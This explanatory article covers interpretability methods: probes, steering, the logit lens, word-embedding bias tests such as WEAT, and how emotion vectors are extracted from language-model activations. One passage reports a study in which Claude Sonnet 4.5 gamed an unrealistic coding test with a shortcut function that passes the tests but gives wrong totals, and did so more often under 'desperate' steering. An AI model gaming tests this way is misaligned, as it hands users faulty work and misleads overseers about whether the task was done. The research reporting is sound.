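# Reading emotion and social attributes in the internal representations of language models, and detecting anomalies in them

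## What is being read: token embeddings, activations and directions

A large language model is a program that predicts how a text will continue. It represents the text as vectors, which are ordered lists of numbers, and computes every prediction from them. Interpretability researchers, who study how such models work internally, look for meaning in these vectors. Some measure emotional content, for instance whether the vectors for a passage resemble those for sad or angry text. Others measure social associations, such as a link between an occupation and a gender, or try to recover what a model has inferred about the person typing. The vectors also help researchers detect anomalies, since a vector far outside the usual range can indicate a defective vocabulary entry or an unusual input.

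Most of these readings take only multiplication, addition and square roots to compute. Interpreting the result is harder and depends first on where in the model the vector comes from.

### From a sentence to a prediction

*PatchLens* (2026), a paper by Lincroft, Chan and colleagues on a browser tool for looking inside models, uses the unfinished sentence "The Colosseum is in" as an example. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, first splits this text into tokens, which are often words or parts of words. Each token has its own number in the model's vocabulary. Short common words usually take one token each, but "Colosseum" takes four in Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Other models may split it differently.

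The model then looks up each token's vector, called the token embedding, in a table. This vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

Next comes a stack of layers; GPT-3, a model from 2020, has 96. Each layer computes something from the current vectors and adds its result to them. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total at each token position the residual stream. If e is the token embedding and o(1), o(2) and so on are the outputs of successive layers, the vector after layer ℓ is

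h(ℓ) = e + o(1) + o(2) + … + o(ℓ)

This vector h(ℓ) is the activation at that layer and position. Each layer adds to the stream, so what one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it by adding its negative.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final activation by a matrix U, the unembedding. This gives one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total. If the vocabulary contained only "Rome", with a logit of 3, and "Paris", with a logit of 1, their probabilities would be 0.88 and 0.12. The model picks a token using these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs again.

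The unembedding is not the inverse of the embedding, despite its name. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a transformer that has no layers, so the token embedding goes straight to the unembedding. The best such a model can do is predict which token usually follows the current one. Given "Barack", it should give "Obama" a high score, whereas an inverse would return "Barack".

### Why the same token has different activations

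A token embedding is the same in every sentence because the model retrieves it from the table before taking context into account. An activation, by contrast, depends on the preceding text. For example, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Eiffel Tower is in" both end with the token "in", which has the same embedding in both, but the model continues the first with "Rome" and the second with "Paris". The unembedding matrix is the same in both runs, so the final activations at "in" must differ.

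The difference comes from attention, the part of each layer that takes information from one token's residual stream and adds it to another's. Each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. The activation at the opening "The" is therefore identical in the two sentences, because they differ only later, while the activation at "in" can carry information about the building.

A reading from the embedding table describes a vocabulary entry in general. Searches for glitch tokens, entries that make a model behave erratically, often begin with this table. A reading from an activation describes one token at one position in one text, at one layer, so anyone reporting it has to specify the position and the layer.

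### Measuring along a direction

A direction is a vector that represents a concept, and a reading measures how far an activation extends along it. In a simplified example where vectors have two numbers instead of the thousands in a real model, the direction for "sad" is v = (3, 4) and the activation at some token is a = (2, 1).

The dot product multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds the results: a · v = 2×3 + 1×4 = 10. The length of a vector is the square root of its dot product with itself, which gives |v| = √25 = 5 and |a| = √5 ≈ 2.24. Two further measures follow:

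- projection of a onto v = (a · v) / |v| = 10 / 5 = 2
- cosine similarity of a and v = (a · v) / (|a| × |v|) = 10 / (2.24 × 5) ≈ 0.89

The projection is how far a extends in the direction of v. Cosine similarity depends only on the angle between a and v, and ranges from 1 (same direction) through 0 (right angle) to −1 (opposite direction). Comparing a few more activations with v = (3, 4) shows how the measures differ.

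| Activation | Dot product | Projection | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 10 | 2 | 0.89 |
| (4, 2) | 20 | 4 | 0.89 |
| (4, −3) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (−3, −4) | −25 | −5 | −1 |

Doubling the activation from (2, 1) to (4, 2) doubles the projection but doesn't change the cosine. A long activation can therefore have a large projection even if it is poorly aligned with the direction, while a very short one can still have a large cosine. Logits are also dot products. The unembedding matrix has one row per token, and the logit of "Rome" is the dot product of that token's row with the final activation.

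### Probes, interventions and the logit lens

A probe is a simple classifier or projection that predicts a property from embeddings or activations. To build one for sadness, a researcher collects labeled texts, records the model's activation vector a for each, and fits a direction w and a constant b so that w · a + b is high for sad texts and low for the rest. The researcher then tests whether the probe can also classify texts that were not used to fit it.

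Steering changes the activation instead of measuring it. The researcher adds a multiple of a direction to the activation while the model runs and compares the output with that of an ordinary run. Adding three units along v to the activation (2, 1) gives (3.8, 3.4), and the projection rises from 2 to 5. Ablation removes the part of the activation that lies along the direction. For (2, 1), this means subtracting two units along v, which leaves (0.8, −0.6), whose projection onto v is zero.

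Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the main directions of variation in a set of vectors without using labels. The first component is the direction along which the vectors vary most, the second is the direction of greatest variation at right angles to the first, and so on. The vectors (−2, −1), (0, 0) and (2, 1) all lie on one line, so their first component accounts for all of the variation. The researcher has to work out what each component stands for, usually from the items at its two ends.

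The logit lens applies the unembedding at an intermediate layer instead of the last one. It computes U h(ℓ) and lists the tokens with the highest scores. Lincroft and colleagues did this for the Eiffel Tower prompt, and the layer 20 activation at "Tower" gave "France" first and "Paris" third. The logit lens also works on directions. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) applied it to emotion vectors in Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each emotion vector is a direction built from text about one emotion. The vector for "sad" raised the scores of "grief", "tears" and "lonely".

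The logit lens relies on a middle layer arranging information in the same way as the last one, which it may not do. Belrose and colleagues (2023) found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that the logit lens failed to give plausible predictions for the models BLOOM and GPT-Neo. Their alternative, the tuned lens, learns a correction for each layer and computes U(A h(ℓ) + c), where the matrix A and the vector c translate that layer's activations into the form that the last layer uses. Even a plausible list of tokens is limited evidence, because later layers may change which token ranks first, and information that matters later may never appear near the top.

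### Why researchers look for directions

A single entry of an activation is a poor place to look for a concept, because nothing in the architecture makes, say, the 300th entry meaningful. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that interacts with it, without changing the model's behavior. A direction is a more natural guess, because each layer takes its input from the stream through a linear map, which amounts to a set of dot products. If a concept lies along a direction, any later layer can read it with a single dot product.

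The idea goes back to experiments on vectors for single words. In 2013, researchers found that subtracting the vector for "queen" from the vector for "king" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "woman" from "man", as if one direction stood for gender (Lee, Canby et al., *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, 2026). The linear representation hypothesis generalises such findings to the claim that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives a simple formal version, in which an activation is a sum of concept vectors, h = c(1) + c(2) + … + c(n). Under this formula, the activation for a sentence about a grieving dog owner would include a vector for dogs, another for grief, and many more.

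The idea that features are directions remains a working hypothesis. The evidence is against its strong form, that every feature a network uses is a direction. Lee and colleagues list studies in which the days of the week lie on a circle and numbers on a spiral. The weak form, that some features are directions, has plenty of support but is very hard to refute, because finding a feature that isn't a direction doesn't contradict it.

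Whether a linear probe can read a feature can also depend on how the researcher defines that feature. Nanda and colleagues (2023) probed a small model that others had trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes trained to distinguish black stones from white ones were right 62 to 75% of the time. When the categories were "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, accuracy reached 99%. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linearity makes sense only for a stated model, layer, feature and set of test data, and they find that many papers assume linearity to justify their methods without testing it. So finding a good direction for "sad" in one model does not guarantee that there is one for "jealous", or for "sad" in another model.

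### Present, used, shown

Any reading raises three separate questions: whether the information is present in the activation, whether the model uses it, and whether it appears in the output.

If a probe predicts a property well on new texts, the activations contain information from which the property can be worked out. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, cautions that this result still needs a comparison, because the wording of the input may already reveal the property.

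Testing whether a model uses the information a probe reads requires an intervention such as steering or ablation. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) separated the features behind a probe's reading into those that also contributed to the model's output and those that affected only the probe. Ablating the probe-only features changed the reading but not the model's behaviour. Ablating the shared features flipped the output far more often. A probe's reading can therefore be accurate partly because of information that does not affect the model's behaviour.

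The third question concerns the model's output text. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the last layer recovered the correct answer in 73.9% of the trials where the model had answered incorrectly, 37 times the chance rate. Information about the correct answer had reached the last layer but did not appear in the output.

Sofroniew and colleagues report a case where the answers differ for an emotion concept. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to write a function that sums a list of numbers, and one test required an unrealistic speed. The numbers in the test lists were evenly spaced, so the model could pass by checking a few entries and applying a formula, but that code would return wrong totals for other lists. In one transcript where it took this shortcut, the reading along the "desperate" vector rose as attempts failed and fell once the tests passed, which bears on whether the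 concept was present.

To test whether the model uses the "desperate" vector, Sofroniew and colleagues steered the model by adding the vector to its activations or subtracting it. Without steering, the model gamed the test in 30% of runs. Adding the vector at 5% of the typical length of an activation raised the rate to 100%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to zero. The increase alone would show only that artificially adding the vector can change behaviour, but the fall to zero gives some reason to think that its ordinary level matters too, at least on this task. A representation of an emotion concept is not evidence of feeling, and the researchers state that their results do not imply any subjective experience.

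The example transcript from the runs steered toward "desperate" contained no clear sign of desperation. The model reasoned in an even tone about formulas and test inputs, then wrote the faulty function. Steering away from "calm" by the same amount also produced gaming in every run, but that example transcript contained outbursts in capital letters and an explicit question about whether the model was supposed to cheat.

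## Measuring social associations in word vectors

The first studies of social associations in vectors used word embeddings, tables that hold one fixed vector for each word. They resemble the token embedding table inside a language model, but researchers build them as separate tools. An algorithm such as word2vec or GloVe uses a large body of text to adjust the vectors, often of 300 numbers each, until words that occur in similar contexts have similar vectors. Developers used these tables in search engines and text classifiers.

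Language models have since replaced these tables for most purposes, so the results from 2016 to 2020 are mainly of historical interest. Researchers have applied the same methods to newer models, where most of the objections to the methods still hold.

### A direction for gender

In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016), Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues studied word2vec vectors trained on Google News articles. The title is an analogy they found in these vectors, where the difference between "man" and "woman" was close to the difference between "computer programmer" and "homemaker".

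"Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?" derived a gender direction from ten word pairs, including she/he, woman/man and mother/father. A single pair such as woman/man would have been unreliable, because "man" is also an exclamation and a verb. The paper subtracted one vector from the other in each pair, then ran a principal component analysis on the ten differences. The first component accounted for most of the variation and was used as the gender direction g. All the word vectors had length 1, so a word's projection onto g equals its cosine with g.

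Projecting occupations onto the simpler difference between "she" and "he" put "homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" at one end and "maestro", "skipper" and "protege" at the other. The ordering had a rank correlation of 0.51 with American crowd workers' ratings of how stereotyped each occupation is. Its correlation with the ordering from a GloVe table trained on web pages was higher, at 0.81, so the ordering cannot be due to the news articles or word2vec alone. The effect was typically modest, with an average absolute cosine with g of 0.08 across 327 occupation words, compared with about 0.05 expected for two random directions in 300 dimensions.

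Gender can also affect the similarity of two words that are both neutral by definition. "Receptionist" was closer to "softball" than to "football". For two words w and v, Bolukbasi and colleagues measured how much of the similarity depends on g:

β(w, v) = (w · v − cos(w′, v′)) / (w · v)

Here w′ and v′ are the two vectors after subtracting their projections onto g. β was 67% for "receptionist" and "softball" and −1% for "pitcher" and "softball", as expected, since "pitcher" is a softball term.

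The remedy has two steps. Neutralizing removes the component along the gender direction from the vector of every word that should be neutral, then rescales the vector to length 1. Equalizing then adjusts pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that a neutral word like "babysit" is equally close to both. Equalizing also erases useful differences between the paired words, such as the meaning of "grandfather" in "to grandfather a regulation", which "grandmother" lacks.

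The method worked by its own measure. Crowd workers judged 19% of the table's top 150 she–he analogies to be stereotyped before the two steps and 6% afterward. The answer to "he is to doctor as she is to what" changed from "nurse" to "physician". Scores on three standard tests of word similarity and analogy changed by less than half a point.

### The Word Embedding Association Test

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, adapted the Implicit Association Test (IAT), in which psychologists time how quickly people pair one category of words with another. Their version, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), replaces reaction times with cosines between word vectors and needs no gender direction.

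The test needs two equal-sized sets of target words, X and Y, and two sets of attribute words, A and B. The association score of a single word w is

s(w, A, B) = (mean cosine of w with the words in A) − (mean cosine of w with the words in B)

The test statistic adds up the scores of the words in X and subtracts the sum for Y. The effect size puts the difference on a standard scale:

d = (mean score in X − mean score in Y) / (standard deviation of the scores in X and Y together)

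Suppose X is "engineer" and "mechanic", Y is "nurse" and "librarian", A is "he" and "man", and B is "she" and "woman". Invented cosines might give the following scores.

| Target word | he | man | she | woman | Score s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| engineer | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.38 − 0.20 = 0.18 |
| mechanic | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.36 − 0.26 = 0.10 |
| nurse | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.22 − 0.42 = −0.20 |
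| librarian | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.24 − 0.32 = −0.08 |

The test statistic is (0.18 + 0.10) − (−0.20 − 0.08) = 0.56. The mean scores are 0.14 and −0.14, and the standard deviation of all four scores is 0.149, so d = 0.28 / 0.149 ≈ 1.88.

A permutation test then measures how often a random division of the same target words would give a statistic at least as large. Four words can be split into two labeled pairs in six ways, and the other five splits give statistics of 0.20, 0.04, −0.04, −0.20 and −0.56. The observed split has the largest statistic, but one split in six gives a p-value of about 0.17, which is far from significant. (Caliskan and colleagues count only splits whose statistic exceeds the observed one, which would give a p-value of zero here.) With eight words on each side there are 12,870 splits, so p-values can be much smaller.

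The effect size, d, measures how cleanly the two target sets separate, not how strong the associations are. It can't exceed 2 when the sets are equal in size. If every score in the table were a tenth as large, d would still be 1.88. It also compares the two sets only with each other, so adding 0.3 to all four scores would leave d unchanged, even though every word, including "nurse", would then lean toward the male terms.

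Caliskan and colleagues applied the test to GloVe word vectors trained on 840 billion tokens of web text, using word lists from published IAT studies.

| Association tested | Effect size in people (IAT) | Effect size in word vectors (WEAT) |
|---|---|---|
| Male names with career, female names with family | 0.72 | 1.81 |
| Male terms with mathematics, female terms with arts | 0.82 | 1.06 |
| Male terms with science, female terms with arts | 1.47 | 1.24 |

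The effects in the two columns have the same direction, but their sizes are not comparable because the IAT figures describe variation among people and the WEAT figures describe variation among words. The WEAT also linked flowers with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones, and it linked European-American names with pleasant words more than it did African-American names. Word2vec vectors gave significant effects in all the same tests.

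Some of these associations accurately describe the world. For 50 occupations, a version of the score for single words correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women in the job, according to 2015 US labor statistics. For 50 names that both men and women use, it correlated at 0.84 with the share of people with the name who are women. A high score therefore doesn't distinguish a prejudice from a fact about employment, and whether either matters depends on how someone uses the vectors. Caliskan and colleagues give the example of a program that rates movie reviews by adding up how pleasant each word is. It would rate the same review differently depending on the actors' names.

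### What remains after the direction is gone

Neutralizing leaves everything at right angles to the gender direction in place. For example, if word vectors have three entries and the first is the gender direction, neutralizing changes "nurse" from (0.6, 0.8, 0) to (0, 1, 0) and "engineer" from (−0.6, 0, 0.8) to (0, 0, 1). Neither has any gender reading left, but they still differ in the other two entries. If "receptionist" has a large second entry and "mechanic" a large third one, "nurse" is still grouped with "receptionist" and "engineer" with "mechanic", as they were before neutralizing.

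Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that this happens in real tables of word vectors. They took the 500 most male-leaning and 500 most female-leaning words in the original Google News vectors, excluding words that are gendered by definition. They then sorted the neutralized vectors of these words into two clusters with k-means, an algorithm that groups vectors by closeness, without gender labels. The clusters matched the original lean of 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before debiasing and about 50% expected by chance.

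A second experiment trained a classifier on 1,000 words with a strong gender lean and tested it on 4,000 others. It correctly predicted the original lean of 88.9% of them, compared with 98.3% before debiasing. The classifier could use curved boundaries, which let it detect patterns that no single direction captures. WEAT, using first names instead of words like "he" and "she", still found significant associations of gender with career and family, with mathematics and arts, and with science and arts, though the last was barely significant (p = 0.047).

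Gonen and Goldberg also tested a variant of GloVe whose training confined most gender information to one entry of each vector, which users could then drop. The classifier was even more accurate on these vectors, at 96.5%. They argue that the classifier succeeds because both methods leave the similarities between most pairs of words almost unchanged. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

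How much of this should be called "gender bias" is debatable. The strongly female words included "breastfeeding" and "sew", and the strongly male ones "teammates" and "training camp", so part of the grouping probably reflects subject matter such as sport. Bolukbasi and colleagues had already pointed out that "mathematician" and "geometry" both lean male but are similar for good reasons. Gonen and Goldberg see the same practical danger either way. A program that screens résumés could learn from past decisions to prefer one cluster of words, and so favor men without using any explicitly gendered term. Their evidence for this danger is strong, since a classifier trained on some of the words generalized to thousands of others.

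The gender direction can therefore measure an association well even if the vectors also encode it elsewhere. The same problem arises when researchers try to erase a concept from a language model's activations to test whether the model uses it.

### Whether the score predicts an application's behavior

WEAT is an intrinsic measure, which uses only the vectors. An extrinsic measure compares how well an application works for different groups of people. Much of the research on debiasing assumed that reducing bias on intrinsic measures would also reduce it on extrinsic ones. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, found no earlier study that had confirmed this.

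They trained word2vec and fastText tables, measured each with WEAT, and built applications on them. They then weakened or strengthened the associations in the tables and measured both the tables and the applications again. One method changed the training text. Removing some sentences like "She was a talented housekeeper" weakens a stereotype, while removing sentences that contradict it strengthens it. The other method moved selected word vectors closer together or further apart after training. They avoided removing a gender direction because, as Gonen and Goldberg had shown, this hardly changes which words are neighbors.

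One application was coreference resolution, the task of identifying whom a pronoun refers to. The test, WinoBias, compares sentences where "he" refers to a physician and "she" to a secretary with sentences where the pronouns are swapped. The other was hate speech detection on English and Spanish tweets. For both applications, the researchers compared gaps between groups in precision (the share of the system's positive answers that are right) and recall (the share of true cases it finds).

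No correlation held across the experiments. In coreference, there was a moderate positive correlation for word2vec but none for fastText. In English hate speech detection, recall correlated positively with WEAT when the researchers had moved the vectors and negatively when they had changed the training text, so the combined data showed no correlation. The detectors also differed before any modification. The one built on fastText was 10 points more precise for hate speech against men than against women, while the one built on word2vec was 4 points less precise.

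The Spanish experiments needed new word lists because nearly all the nouns for science, mathematics and the arts in an existing translation of WEAT were grammatically feminine. Words that share a grammatical gender tend to have similar vectors regardless of their meaning. The new lists corrected the imbalance, but the Spanish results had fewer data points and are weaker evidence than the English ones.

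In *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, Katô and Miyao (2024) objected that the intrinsic and extrinsic metrics being compared had often measured different things. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues considered coreference the closest possible match to WEAT because both involve careers. But WEAT's career list has words like "salary" and "office", and another of its tests compares mathematics with the arts, whereas the coreference dataset WinoBias is about particular jobs. A table of word vectors could associate mathematics with men and still show no gender difference between physicians and secretaries.

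Katô and Miyao therefore took their word lists from the application tests. For WinoBias they used its stereotypically male and female jobs as targets, with "he", "him", "she" and "her" as attributes. For hate speech they picked words characteristic of hateful tweets and of each group. They generated 45 word embeddings with different levels of bias and computed rank correlations between WEAT and the application gaps. The ranges below cover the two embedding algorithms and the gaps in precision, recall and F1, which combines precision and recall.

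| Application measure | Original WEAT word lists | Matched word lists |
|---|---|---|
| Coreference, gender | −0.22 to 0.11 | 0.83 to 0.91 |
| Hate speech detection, gender | −0.25 to 0.24 | −0.14 to 0.33 |
| Hate speech detection, race | −0.17 to 0.08 | −0.23 to 0.24 |

For coreference, matching the words turned almost no correlation into a strong one. Part of the gain arose because, in the matched condition, Katô and Miyao also used an expanded version of the matched lists to alter the tables, so they varied the same associations that both tests then measured. The high correlations show that WEAT can track a known change in a closely related application, but not that it would find an unknown problem in a new one. Even a table with a WEAT score of zero led to an F1 gap of about 0.1 in coreference.

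Hate speech detection remained unpredictable even when the words were matched. Katô and Miyao suggest that this is because WinoBias mainly involves linking a job with a pronoun, which is close to what a cosine between two words measures, while whether a tweet containing a hateful word is hate speech depends on the rest of the tweet. They could not confirm this explanation, and they advise against using WEAT as a substitute for testing the application.

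### Association tests on current models

WEAT can also be applied to current embedding models, which are neural networks that return one vector for a whole text. Some are used to match applicants with jobs. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) ran the test on two of them, Gemma-embedding and Qwen3-embedding. It compared 20 job postings in "agentic" language, which stresses qualities such as drive and independence, with 20 in "communal" language, which stresses care and cooperation. The agentic postings were more strongly associated with male terms. The paper also studied bias in the behavior of chat models, but because those were different models, it treats the WEAT result as indirect evidence and makes no causal claim.

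The Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT) extends WEAT by placing each word in a short, fixed sentence. *Unified Work Embeddings* (2025) applied SEAT to MPNet and to a model built from MPNet for job-related text. Both showed significant associations between gender and occupation. Training on job data barely changed the association on a standard SEAT test but strengthened it on a comparison of engineering and arts occupations.

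SEAT's short template sentences are poor substitutes for résumés. *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* (2026), an audit of embedding models for hiring, therefore used Bias-in-Bios instead of SEAT. Bias-in-Bios is a set of real biographies, each labeled with gender and one of 28 professions.

Cosines are also less reliable in these models. *Understanding the Self-Reflection Mechanisms of LLMs through Biased Attitude Associations* (2026) points to anisotropy, the tendency of context-dependent vectors to crowd into a few directions. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (−1, 0) have a cosine of −1, but adding a third entry of 10 to both raises it to 0.98. With such a large shared component, differences in meaning barely change the cosine, and differences in the component's size can distort a comparison. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) proposes whitening the vectors before the test,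 which removes correlations between entries and gives every direction the same variance.

Other researchers test for associations in a model's written answers instead of its vectors. In the LLM Word Association Test, a chat model receives a list of words and has to assign each one to a name such as "Ben" or "Julia". *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the scoring, which adds the proportions of stereotyped choices in the two word categories and subtracts 1. If a model gives 90% of career words to Ben and 80% of family words to Julia, its score is 0.7. Earlier work had found systematic bias on this test in models that showed little bias when asked directly. Despite the similar name, a score on this test can't stand in for a WEAT result on the model's vectors.

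The link between intrinsic and extrinsic measures is still unsettled for language models. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) reviews studies that found weak or negligible correlations after fine-tuning, and others that found stronger ones when developers adapt a model through prompts or use it to write summaries. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) attributes some of this conflict to a problem Katô and Miyao had found in word vectors, where studies used different measures for intrinsic and extrinsic bias, and designs a common measure for both. A common measure makes the comparison fairer but doesn't guarantee that the two results will agree. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) reaches the conclusion given in its title, and notes that an intrinsic score can change while the model's behavior stays the same.

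## Extracting an emotion direction from labelled text

Bolukbasi and colleagues could derive a gender direction from ten word pairs because each word had one fixed vector. A language model's activation for a word depends on the surrounding text, and many emotions have no obvious opposite to pair them with. To find a direction for "sad", researchers therefore collect many passages that depict sadness and compare the model's activations on them with those on other passages.

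### The procedure used on Claude Sonnet 4.5

Sofroniew and colleagues began with a list of 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate". They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write one-paragraph stories in which a character experiences a given emotion. The model wrote 12 stories for each emotion on each of 100 topics, which made 1,200 stories per emotion and 205,200 in all. The researchers read ten stories for each of thirty emotions to check that they contained the intended emotion.

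The model then processed each story as input while the researchers recorded the residual stream at every layer. They averaged the activations over all tokens from the 50th on, because the opening of a story may not yet show what the character feels. If h(t) is the activation at token t and the story has T tokens, the story's vector at a given layer is

a = [h(50) + h(51) + … + h(T)] / (T − 49)

Averaging the 1,200 story vectors for an emotion e gives m(e). The emotion vector is this average minus the average over all emotions:

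v(e) = m(e) − [m(1) + m(2) + … + m(171)] / 171

This is called a difference of means. The subtraction removes whatever all the stories have in common, such as being short pieces of fiction. Topics should largely cancel too, because every emotion appears equally often with each of the 100 topics. They would cancel exactly if each story's activation were the sum of a topic part and an emotion part, because the average topic part would be the same in every m(e). Real activations don't separate this way, since a proud story and a frightened story on the same topic involve different events.

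### Removing directions found in neutral text

Readings along these vectors sometimes varied with things unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, Sofroniew and colleagues ran the model on emotionally neutral transcripts and applied principal component analysis to the activations. Emotion should vary little in such text, so the main directions of variation probably reflect other properties, such as format or subject matter.

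They kept just enough of the top components, u(1) to u(k), to account for 50% of the variance. Each component has length 1 and is at right angles to the others. The cleaned emotion vector is what remains after subtracting the part of v(e) along each of them:

v′(e) = v(e) − [v(e) · u(1)] u(1) − … − [v(e) · u(k)] u(k)

In a made-up example with three emotions and three entries per vector, the third entry rises with the amount of dialogue in a text. The angry stories have the most dialogue because their characters argue. The average of the three emotions' mean vectors is (2, 3, 7).

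| Emotion | Mean activation | Minus the overall mean | After removing the neutral component |
|---|---|---|---|
| happy | (5, 3, 6) | (3, 0, −1) | (3, 0, 0) |
| sad | (1, 1, 4) | (−1, −2, −3) | (−1, −2, 0) |
| angry | (0, 5, 11) | (−2, 2, 4) | (−2, 2, 0) |

Neutral texts also differ in how much dialogue they contain. If the three entries of their activations are uncorrelated and have variances of 1, 1 and 8, the first principal component is u = (0, 0, 1). It accounts for 80% of the variance, so no second component is necessary. The dot product of the "angry" vector with u is 4, and subtracting 4u leaves (−2, 2, 0).

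A calm conversation might have the activation (0, 0, 10), and an angry passage without dialogue might have (−2, 2, 0). Their projections onto the uncleaned "angry" vector are 8.2 and 1.6, so the calm conversation looks far angrier. Their projections onto the cleaned vector are 0 and 2.8.

The method removes only what varies in the neutral texts. If these all contained the same amount of dialogue, the dialogue confound would stay in the "angry" vector. If the supposedly neutral texts differed in how pleasant they were, cleaning could remove emotional content. For example, with u = (1, 0, 0), the "happy" vector would shrink from (3, 0, −1) to (0, 0, −1). The 50% threshold is a compromise between these two risks.

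Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, measured how much the step matters. He repeated the procedure on Google's Gemma 2 27B, a base model, which has learned to continue text but has not been trained as an assistant. The original stories and transcripts were not public, so he had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write a new set from the published prompts, including 500 neutral dialogues.

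Cleaning removed 18% of the variance in Gemma's emotion vectors and slightly raised the correlation between their main axis and human ratings of pleasantness, from 0.68 to 0.72. Sofroniew and colleagues also report that cleaning reduced some of the token-to-token fluctuation, but that their qualitative findings held without it. Cleaning can fail to remove writing habits that vary only within fiction, such as how often the narrator describes a character's body, because the neutral texts are dialogues with an AI assistant and the emotional ones are fiction.

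### Choosing a layer

Sofroniew and colleagues took most of their readings about two-thirds of the way through the model. They found that early layers mainly encode the emotional tone of individual words, while later layers combine that tone with context and represent the emotion relevant to the text the model is about to produce. In early layers, for example, the reading at an emotion word is nearly the same whether the text says someone is feeling that emotion or not feeling it.

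In Gemma, two-thirds depth is layer 31 of 46. Hollowell computed the cosine between every pair of emotion vectors at each layer, then compared the resulting patterns across layers. The patterns at layers 27 to 34 had a similarity of 0.999 to the one at layer 31, so choosing a nearby layer would have changed little. Before layer 22, the similarity was around 0.9.

The logit lens showed a change in the same region. Hollowell ranked the 256,000 tokens of Gemma's vocabulary by the score each emotion vector gave them. The median rank of the emotion's own word improved from about 23,700 at layer 22 to 5,400 at layer 23.

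Other models may need a different depth. Jeong (2026), in *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, tested four layers of the 24-layer SmolLM2-1.7B. The average cosine similarity between emotion vectors was 0.96 a quarter of the way through, 0.36 halfway, 0.41 at three-quarters and 0.93 at the end. Jeong chose the halfway point because the vectors were most distinct there. This criterion is easy to apply, but the layer where the vectors are most distinct may not be the one where they most affect the output.

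### Other texts and other ways to fit a direction

Generated stories let researchers balance topics and produce as many examples as they need. But their labels record which emotion the model was told to depict, and the model may depict it in a stereotyped way. The main alternative is text that people wrote and others labeled, such as GoEmotions, a collection of English Reddit comments. These comments are closer to how people express emotion, but nobody controlled their topics, and many are shorter than 50 tokens.

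Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025), in *Emotions Where Art Thou*, built their representation of emotion from neutral sentences that a model had rewritten to express various emotions. They tested it on eight datasets of human-written text, including GoEmotions, German plays and Hindi short stories.

They also extracted a subspace, rather than one direction per emotion. For each sentence, they averaged the activations over all tokens. They then subtracted the overall mean and applied singular value decomposition, which on centered data finds the same directions as principal component analysis. The top 50 directions form the subspace. Because the procedure ignores the labels, it depends on emotion being the main systematic difference among the sentences. If the sentences differed more in subject matter, the leading directions would reflect that instead.

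A subspace can represent mixtures of emotions that a single direction would lose, but naming the emotion still requires fitting a classifier. Reichman and colleagues compared the average activation for each emotion in the human texts with the average for the same emotion in the rewritten sentences. Mean cosines ranged from 0.83 to 0.94, depending on the model and on whether the texts were in English. These figures should be compared with the cosines between different emotions, because any component shared by all emotions raises both. Individual texts were harder to classify, and linear classifiers working within the subspace were right 39 to 47% of the time. The chance rate depends on how many emotion labels a dataset has.

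Logistic regression fits a probe's direction w and constant b so that the predicted probability of an emotion, 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · a + b))), matches the labels as closely as possible. It can outperform a difference of means when the signal is weak compared with other variation in the activations, but it can also overfit. Gemma's activations have 4,608 entries, and with fewer texts than entries, a linear classifier can almost always separate the training examples perfectly, even if the labels are random.

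Sofroniew and colleagues trained a logistic regression probe to look for a lasting record of a character's emotion, one that is present even when the character hides the emotion or talks about something else. The probe distinguished 15 emotions in five kinds of dialogue. Its accuracy on held-out dialogues ranged from 39% to 83%, where chance would give 7%. But on ordinary documents its readings were weak, and the passages with the highest readings had little discernible emotional content. The researchers suspect that the probe had learned quirks of the generated dialogues.

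This result is a reason for caution about accuracy on held-out data from the same source. It isn't a fair comparison of the two methods, because the probe had a harder target. Hollowell also tested the 171 difference-of-means vectors on natural documents. Every vector gave higher readings on its own stories than on these documents, by at least one standard deviation and typically by two. This test favoured the stories, because he had built the vectors from them.

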